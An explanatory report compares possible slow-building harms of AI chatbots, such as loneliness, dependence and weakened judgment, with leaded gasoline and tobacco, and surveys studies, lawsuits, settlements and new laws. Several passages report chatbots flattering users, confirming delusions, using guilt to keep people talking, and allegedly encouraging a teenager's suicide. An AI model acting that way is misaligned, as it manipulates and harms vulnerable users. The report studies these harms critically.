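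### Loneliness is harder to measure than death

Smoking researchers could count deaths from lung cancer, which had once been rare. Loneliness is common and has many causes, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how they feel.

Much larger influences can also hide a small effect. Gallup asked young people to rate their lives on a ten-point scale. Those with comfortable household finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a parent or other caregiver averaged 3.4 points higher than those in the opposite circumstances, even after adjustment for other factors. Researchers studying lead had a similar problem, since a child's family affects IQ far more than a few micrograms of lead do. They overcame it with large samples, careful adjustment and decades of repeated studies.

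Few studies of chatbot use have lasted longer than a few weeks. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, calls the earlier evidence "valuable but fragmented". One of the longest studies so far, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how large a part chatbots played in users' daily lives, how much users turned to them for company, and how much users confided in them. People who scored high at the start usually still scored high a year later. Those who were more engaged at the second survey reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person explained most of the difference.

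This fits the fear that chatbots replace friends, but the study can't establish which changed first, because it measured current chatbot use, time with other people and current well-being all in its second survey. Someone who loses touch with friends may become unhappy and then turn to a chatbot. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for people's earlier well-being and later use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also dropped out, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

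The estimated effect was also tiny. A person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which was associated with about 0.02 standard deviations less well-being. That difference would be impossible to notice in one person. As with lead, even a tiny loss could add up across hundreds of millions of users, but only if chatbots are causing it.

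Researchers could measure more definite outcomes, such as how many hours people spend with friends or how well they handle a difficult conversation without help. These measures would bring the evidence closer to the IQ scores used in research on lead.

### What only the companies can see

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied possible harm in its own users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic researchers did most of the work, but one co-author, Raymond Douglas, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

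They looked for conversations that could disempower users by leaving them with false beliefs, moral judgments that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarized them so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

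| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, people asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, sent them and then expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

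These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Only a very large collection of records can reveal problems this rare. Logs also preserve people's exact words from before anyone suspected harm, so researchers can examine them later. Lead researchers had no comparable archive of drivers' blood samples going back to 1923, so Clair Patterson used ice from Greenland to measure past lead pollution.

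The biggest limitation for studying slow-building harm is that, for privacy reasons, the researchers looked at single conversations and did not follow individual users. If the severe cases were spread evenly, someone who has one conversation a day would have about a 24 percent chance of at least one in a year. If they happened mostly to a small group, most users would never have one, but a few would have them repeatedly. The published rate is consistent with both of these very different problems.

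It is also unclear whether the reported rate of 0.076 percent is too high or too low. The researchers think they missed cases, because few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice harmed them, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. But errors can also inflate the rate of something this rare. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95 percent were within one level. This is a weak test, because on a four-level scale a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

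The data needed to study chatbots are far better than anything the lead researchers had, but outsiders mostly need a company's cooperation to use them. Patterson could measure lead in ice without anyone's permission. Anthropic's logs contain what people told Claude but not how many friends they saw that week. Zhang and colleagues asked people about their social lives but had to rely on users' own accounts of how they used chatbots. Fang and colleagues had both conversation data and information about volunteers' social lives because OpenAI took part.

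### Do models change too fast to study?

Tetraethyl lead was the same compound in 1980 as in 1923, so an old study still applied to the fuel on sale. Chatbots change within months, so a study of one model may not apply to the models people use later. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, and by December about 60 percent of the conversations in its study used a later model, Sonnet 4.5. Zhang and colleagues needed 20 months, from September 2024 to May 2026, to survey people twice.

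Pessimists can argue that a long study of AI will always be out of date by the time it ends. If the harm took as long to appear as lung cancer, researchers would have to follow people through dozens of models, and the companies could dismiss the results as describing a product they no longer sold. The companies would sometimes be right, since even a change of voice altered the results in the MIT trial.

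The trials at MIT and Princeton each took about a month, so researchers could repeat them with every important new model. But trials that short can detect only effects that appear quickly. If researchers had randomly assigned people to smoke for 28 days, they would have seen coughing and nausea but no lung cancer.

Researchers can study what stays the same as chatbots change. Cigarettes changed when filters became common, but smokers still inhaled smoke and still got cancer. With chatbots, the lasting problem might be their tendency to agree with users. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Companies still use people's ratings in training, so successive models could keep the same fault.

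Rapid change also creates natural experiments, because millions of people get a new model at about the same time. Among conversations that users chose to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering ones became more common after May 2025, when new Claude models came out. They don't know why, but different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have begun to trust AI more. A company could get a clearer answer by giving a new model to a random half of its users first and comparing the two halves over several months. Frequent change makes AI harder to study than lead or cigarettes, but such experiments would largely make up for that if companies ran them and published the results.

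### Could companies offer a safer chatbot?

Refiners had to find another source of octane before they could give up lead, and for decades most smokers had nothing that satisfied them as cigarettes did. By contrast, a chatbot company can remove a harmful feature and still sell the chatbot. Companion app companies, for example, could stop using tactics meant to keep users talking when they say goodbye. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used such tactics, for instance making users feel guilty.

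They have a reason not to, because these tactics kept people talking in the audit. The thumbs-up ratings for disempowering conversations suggest a similar conflict between what users like at the time and what is good for them. Giving up lead also cost refiners money, but drivers had not grown attached to it.

It is also unclear what a safer chatbot would be like. Simply making it colder, which seems an obvious answer, might do harm. In a trial by Fang and colleagues, heavy users of a neutral voice, which the researchers had made more professional, socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. The researchers do suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as someone uses it more, and encourage that person to see other people.

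Finding a chatbot's maker should be easy, at least when the maker runs the chatbot, because its logs record which model wrote each message. It would be much harder to show that a chatbot made a particular person lonely, because that person may have used several chatbots and may have been lonely for other reasons.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that many AI harms come from the way models, companies, users and rules interact, so no single part is clearly at fault. Companies may then comply with the rules while the harm moves somewhere else. Paz offers this as theory, without measurements. Lead also came from several sources, and the court in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* let the EPA consider them together.

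Experts broadly agree on who should act. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that this mismatch gives the people who could reduce the risks less reason to do so.

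### Who pays for the research?

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that most of the computer scientists they examined had worked for or taken money from big technology companies, and they compared this with tobacco. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, the Abdallas ask readers to imagine tobacco companies paying for much of the world's largest health policy conference and funding many of its speakers. The imagined conference has over 10,000 researchers, and smoking is one of its many topics. The Abdallas were alluding to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues add that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most accepted papers at the 2023 conference.

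Comparing company funding of AI research to tobacco funding is fair as a warning about dependence, because a researcher who hopes for a grant or a job from a company has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody asks for that. The comparison describes the funders' motives less fairly, since the tobacco companies set up their research committee to calm a scare about cancer, while technology companies pay for much AI research to improve AI. Researchers can still neglect a harm without anyone intending it.

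Industry is involved in the research on chatbots and young people. Four of the eleven researchers on the MIT trial worked at OpenAI, Anthropic studied its own product, and the Pinterest Impact Fund, linked to the social media company Pinterest, supported Gallup's survey. But contrary to what one would expect from tobacco, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic helped produce some of the more worrying findings, while the two Princeton psychologists found no overall harm. There are too few studies to conclude much, but this counts against the idea that the companies are simply paying for reassuring results.

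AI companies also publish warnings about their own products, whereas cigarette makers kept their most damaging findings private. Anthropic published evidence that some of its users came to believe delusions that Claude had confirmed, and that users tended to like disempowering conversations. Other researchers can now look for the same problems elsewhere.

However, the companies choose what to publish. Nobody outside can tell how many worrying results they have withheld, or how many questions they never asked. A published warning can also protect the company that gives it, as the labels on cigarette packs protected tobacco companies in court.

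### Could AI weaken the people who would notice?

Smokers could still understand the evidence about smoking. Ernst Wynder's colleague Evarts Graham was a heavy smoker when they began their study, and he accepted the results and quit. Some pessimists worry that AI is different, because people increasingly use it to decide what to believe. If officials, journalists and scientists rely on AI to summarise evidence and judge arguments, they may be less likely to notice any harm this reliance does.

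There is some evidence of the first step. Sharma and colleagues found people asking Claude who was right in a quarrel or whether to leave a partner, then accepting its answer with little argument. They also suggest that this could affect institutions before AI replaces anyone. If people who work with AI outcompete those who don't, and hand over some of their judgment to it, important work may come to reflect human values less. This could be an early stage of gradual disempowerment.

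But the evidence beyond this is limited. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgment made up less than 0.1 percent of conversations, and the researchers found no case in which a user clearly ended up with values that were not their own. The study covered only individuals, so it doesn't show whether newspapers or regulators are getting worse at noticing problems. People can also lose a skill without losing judgment. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

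AI can also help people notice harm. Claude made it practical to review Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations, which would have taken one person more than 60 years of full-time work at five minutes each. Zhang and colleagues likewise used OpenAI's models to sort hundreds of written descriptions of people's relationships with chatbots.

A model used to find faults in transcripts may share those faults. For example, a model that tends to flatter people may not detect flattery. Kehoe's laboratory had a similar problem, because its air and chemicals contained the lead he was trying to measure. Patterson solved it by cleaning his laboratory. AI researchers can compare a model's ratings with those of people and of other companies' models, but this check will be less reliable if the people use the same chatbots and the companies train their models in similar ways.

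## Are courts and legislatures reacting faster to AI?

The tobacco companies settled with most of the states in 1998, 44 years after the first smoker sued. The same sequence took about four years for social media, the nearest recent precedent for AI. Chatbot makers have faced lawsuits even sooner. One of the first families to sue over a user's death did so about two years after the chatbot was released.

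Most people suing chatbot companies, however, either suffered sudden and obvious harm or are related to someone who did. Courts may respond quickly to a death and still do nothing when millions of people slowly lose a skill.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta knew its app Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. A group of state attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. They accused Meta of designing features that made children use its apps compulsively, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

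The first four states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states for about $17 billion over ten years, as Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Some of the terms depend on whether its rivals, chiefly TikTok and YouTube, accept similar ones:

| | Whatever rivals do | If rivals accept similar terms |
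|---|---|---|
| Payment to the states | $12 billion | About $17 billion |
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |

Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta also agreed to silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

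The states now have a financial reason to press Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty and could find no precedent for it. A month later TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. The 1998 tobacco agreement had a milder incentive. It could reduce a state's payments if the companies that signed lost sales to those that hadn't, unless the state enforced a law making the non-signers set money aside.

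Meta's guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, which is about two days of its 2025 revenue. Unlike cigarettes, Instagram is free, so Meta can't pass the cost on through a higher price that would discourage use. Any benefit has to come from the new limits or from how the states spend the money.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes several critics who doubt that the limits go far enough. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that Meta can keep infinite scroll, a feed that never ends. Others object that the settlement relies too much on parents. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) rejects the comparison with tobacco because, unlike cigarettes, Meta's algorithms keep changing and use data on each person's behaviour.

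An independent auditor will be able to examine Meta's raw data and internal documents, but the states apparently must keep the reports confidential. That could waste a good natural experiment. The limits cover 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds, so researchers with access to the data could compare users just under and just over 18 to learn whether less time on Instagram makes teenagers happier.

### What Meta's own research contributed

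A lawyer for California told jurors on the first day of the trial that they would see a Meta study titled "The young ones are the best ones", according to Newsday's *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta's engineers had good ideas for showing young people less material about eating disorders, but that little of them was left after internal review. Meta's lawyer replied that the company had worked hard on safety and that the states merely disagreed about how to improve it.

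In another set of cases, school districts suing Meta used pretrial discovery to obtain documents on Project Mercury, a 2020 study of people who gave up Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the districts' claim that Meta then shut the research down instead of publishing it. One employee warned that suppressing the findings would resemble what the tobacco industry had done, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*.

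Meta has a reasonable scientific defence. People who expect to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better for that reason alone, and researchers can't give them a placebo version. Legal Reader quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying that Mercury was a pilot meant to get around this problem, and that the company stopped because the pilot failed.

Outsiders had also published similar findings. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), reported that participants' well-being improved slightly. So Meta's unpublished study added less to public knowledge than the tobacco companies' secret experiments would have. It was still useful in court because the states accused Meta of deceiving people, and a company's private beliefs are evidence of deception even if its research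 was flawed.

Meta settled about six years after Project Mercury and five years after the newspaper reports. The tobacco companies' national settlement came 48 years after the large studies of 1950. But the science was much stronger in the tobacco case. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers.

### The $25 billion privacy penalty

On 21 October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion over what Facebook told its users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of Facebook users. News reports sometimes add this to the August settlement for a total of $42 billion, but the two cases concerned different conduct.

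The jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 43,899,720 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $219 billion, but the judge reduced it (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The debt grows by 15 percent a year until Meta pays. Meta expects to win on appeal, and legal experts think the penalty will probably shrink (Olson, 2026, *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*).

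The case has little to do with mental health, but how the penalty is calculated could matter for slow-building harm. When the law sets a penalty for each violation, a state does not have to work out how much each person lost.

### The first chatbot cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, arguing that ChatGPT had encouraged him instead of steering him towards help. OpenAI answered that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

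Smokers' lawyers had to reconstruct decades of smoking, while these families had dated transcripts of what a chatbot told their children in the weeks before the children died. The transcripts don't prove that the chatbot caused a suicide, which usually has several causes, but they give a jury much more to examine than a smoker's memory of cigarettes from 1935.

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, about 15 months after Garcia sued. Tobacco companies, by contrast, refused for four decades to settle with any smoker. Because Character.AI and Google settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

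Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both the lawsuits against the company and its trouble making money. The main cigarette companies still existed in 1998 to pay settlements, but if companion chatbots do harm that takes twenty years to appear, some of their makers may no longer exist by then.

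### The states turn to OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The state's attorney general claims that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI that month.

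Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same lawyers. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Most of their examples involve physical danger, such as chatbots that helped with violence, gave bad medical advice or encouraged delusions.

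The states also complain of harm to critical thinking, and accuse OpenAI of flattering users and imitating human feeling to keep them talking and make them dependent. Dependence and weaker critical thinking could both be slow-building harms. A state first sued over the general cost of smoking 110 years after the first machine-made cigarettes, whereas these states raised both concerns within four years of ChatGPT's release.

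The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating AI companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It has not yet shown that either company broke the law.

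### Who wrote the chatbot's answer?

For years, social media companies had a defence that tobacco companies never had. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that the states got around this by challenging the design of Meta's platforms and the company's public statements rather than users' posts.

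Section 230's protection fits chatbots badly. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and ChatGPT's answers come from a system OpenAI built, not from another user. Ron Wyden, who questioned the tobacco executives about nicotine in 1994 and co-wrote Section 230 two years later, has said that it should not protect companies from the consequences of their own AI products.

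A company could still argue that a chatbot rearranges what other people wrote, either in its training data or in the user's messages. That argument is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it composes advice for a particular teenager. Courts may protect some answers and not others.

Stan writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The best-known ruling, in Garcia's case, dealt mainly with a different defence, Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech. She let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it.

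### What the new laws cover

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first American law aimed at the safety of the most powerful AI models. The California Report, which he had requested, had earlier recommended more disclosure. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places its strictest requirements on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

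Those large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report on their assessments when they release a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report certain dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

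SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. Slow-building harms don't come from a single incident, so the law would not require a company to tell anyone if it found that its chatbot had slightly weakened the reasoning of 100 million people. Leaded gasoline would not have met the definition either, even though it helped lower Americans' IQs by hundreds of millions of points in total.

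Another California law, SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks later, comes closer. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports could reveal a rise in emergencies, but they would not show whether ordinary users were becoming lonelier.

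Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. Three main proposals were under discussion, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding safety standards for companies in general, though the government could still block a particular model it found dangerous |
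| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the 1965 cigarette label law, none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also move part of the burden of proof to the maker, which nobody did for leaded gasoline or cigarettes. But a test before release can detect only what a model does during the test. Finding effects that take years of use to appear requires continuing to study users after release.

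### How much faster is this?

These dates compare the response to three products:

| | Cigarettes | Instagram | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1884 (machine production) | 2010 | 2022 |
| First suit over harm to a user's health | 1954 | By 2022 | 2025 |
| First state suit over harm to users | 1994 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Settlement with most states | 1998 | 2026 | None |
| Years from launch to first state suit | 110 | 13 | 4 |

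Most of the speedup came before the states sued. After that, the tobacco companies took about four years to settle nationally and Meta took about three. Today's attorneys general can also copy the tobacco cases, which showed how to sue a company over harm spread across a whole population. Nobody knew how to do that in the 1950s.

Cigarettes look especially slow in this table because the count starts before most of the harm had appeared. The first smoker sued within four years of the 1950 studies, a delay similar to that of the first chatbot plaintiffs. In 1958, the courts' response to tobacco could have looked fast, but smokers went on to file hundreds of cases without receiving any money. Early lawsuits are therefore a poor guide to when a remedy will arrive.

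Chatbot plaintiffs will probably do better than tobacco plaintiffs did, because some have already received settlements and companies can't point to thirty years of warning labels. But their success may depend on the kind of injury. A parent whose child has died can name a victim, a date and a product, which is much harder to do with confidence for someone whose writing has become slightly worse after ten years of using several chatbots.

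AI has also spread much faster than cigarettes did. Smoking became a mass habit in America about half a century after machine-made cigarettes appeared. By the time Florida sued OpenAI, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Olson points out that a product can change the world long before a court decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A five-year response would be fast compared with the response to tobacco, but it could still come after nearly everyone has started using the product.

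### Could anyone sue over a lost skill?

An ordinary injury claim would probably fail. The person suing would have to show what their skill would have been without the chatbot, and that the loss was serious enough to deserve compensation. Courts are generally cautious about awarding damages for emotional harm when there is no physical injury. Even a strong claim might cost more to bring than it would recover in damages.

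A state has a better chance because it can use consumer protection law without proving each person's loss. But it would need to find a misleading statement, and such a claim works best against a company that studied a harm and hid the results. A company that never checked whether its chatbot weakened people's skills would have much less to hide. If courts punish only concealment, cautious lawyers might advise companies not to do the research.

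Federal law also bans unfair practices, even without deception. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In a 1980 policy statement, it wrote that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", which describes many slow-building harms. It added that emotional and other subjective harm ordinarily doesn't count. A measured loss of skill that lowered people's earnings might qualify, but loneliness probably would not.

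Public nuisance law, which lets governments sue over damage to a whole community, may reach further. School districts have used it to argue that social media caused a mental health crisis among their pupils. In May 2026 Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube paid a Kentucky school district $27 million to settle the first of these cases due for trial in federal court. In a case separate from the privacy penalty, New Mexico won $942 million from Meta over child safety, including $567 million for a fund to reduce harm to young people. Such a fund can pay for counselling or teaching without anyone having to decide which pupils the product harmed.

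All of these claims would need evidence that chatbots caused the harm. The experiments so far have lasted only a few weeks and found small or mixed effects, and a company would use them in its defence. Discovery in the existing cases might produce better evidence, as the failed Cipollone case did for tobacco. A lawyer who demands OpenAI's records to investigate a suicide could also find research on dependence among ordinary users. If the company settles before trial, the public may never see that research.

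The FTC could ask for such research without waiting for a lawsuit or accusing a company of anything. It used its power to demand special reports when it questioned the seven companies in 2025. It could use the same power to order the largest chatbot companies to report what they know about users' skills, loneliness and dependence over several years, and any company that had never studied these would have to say so.
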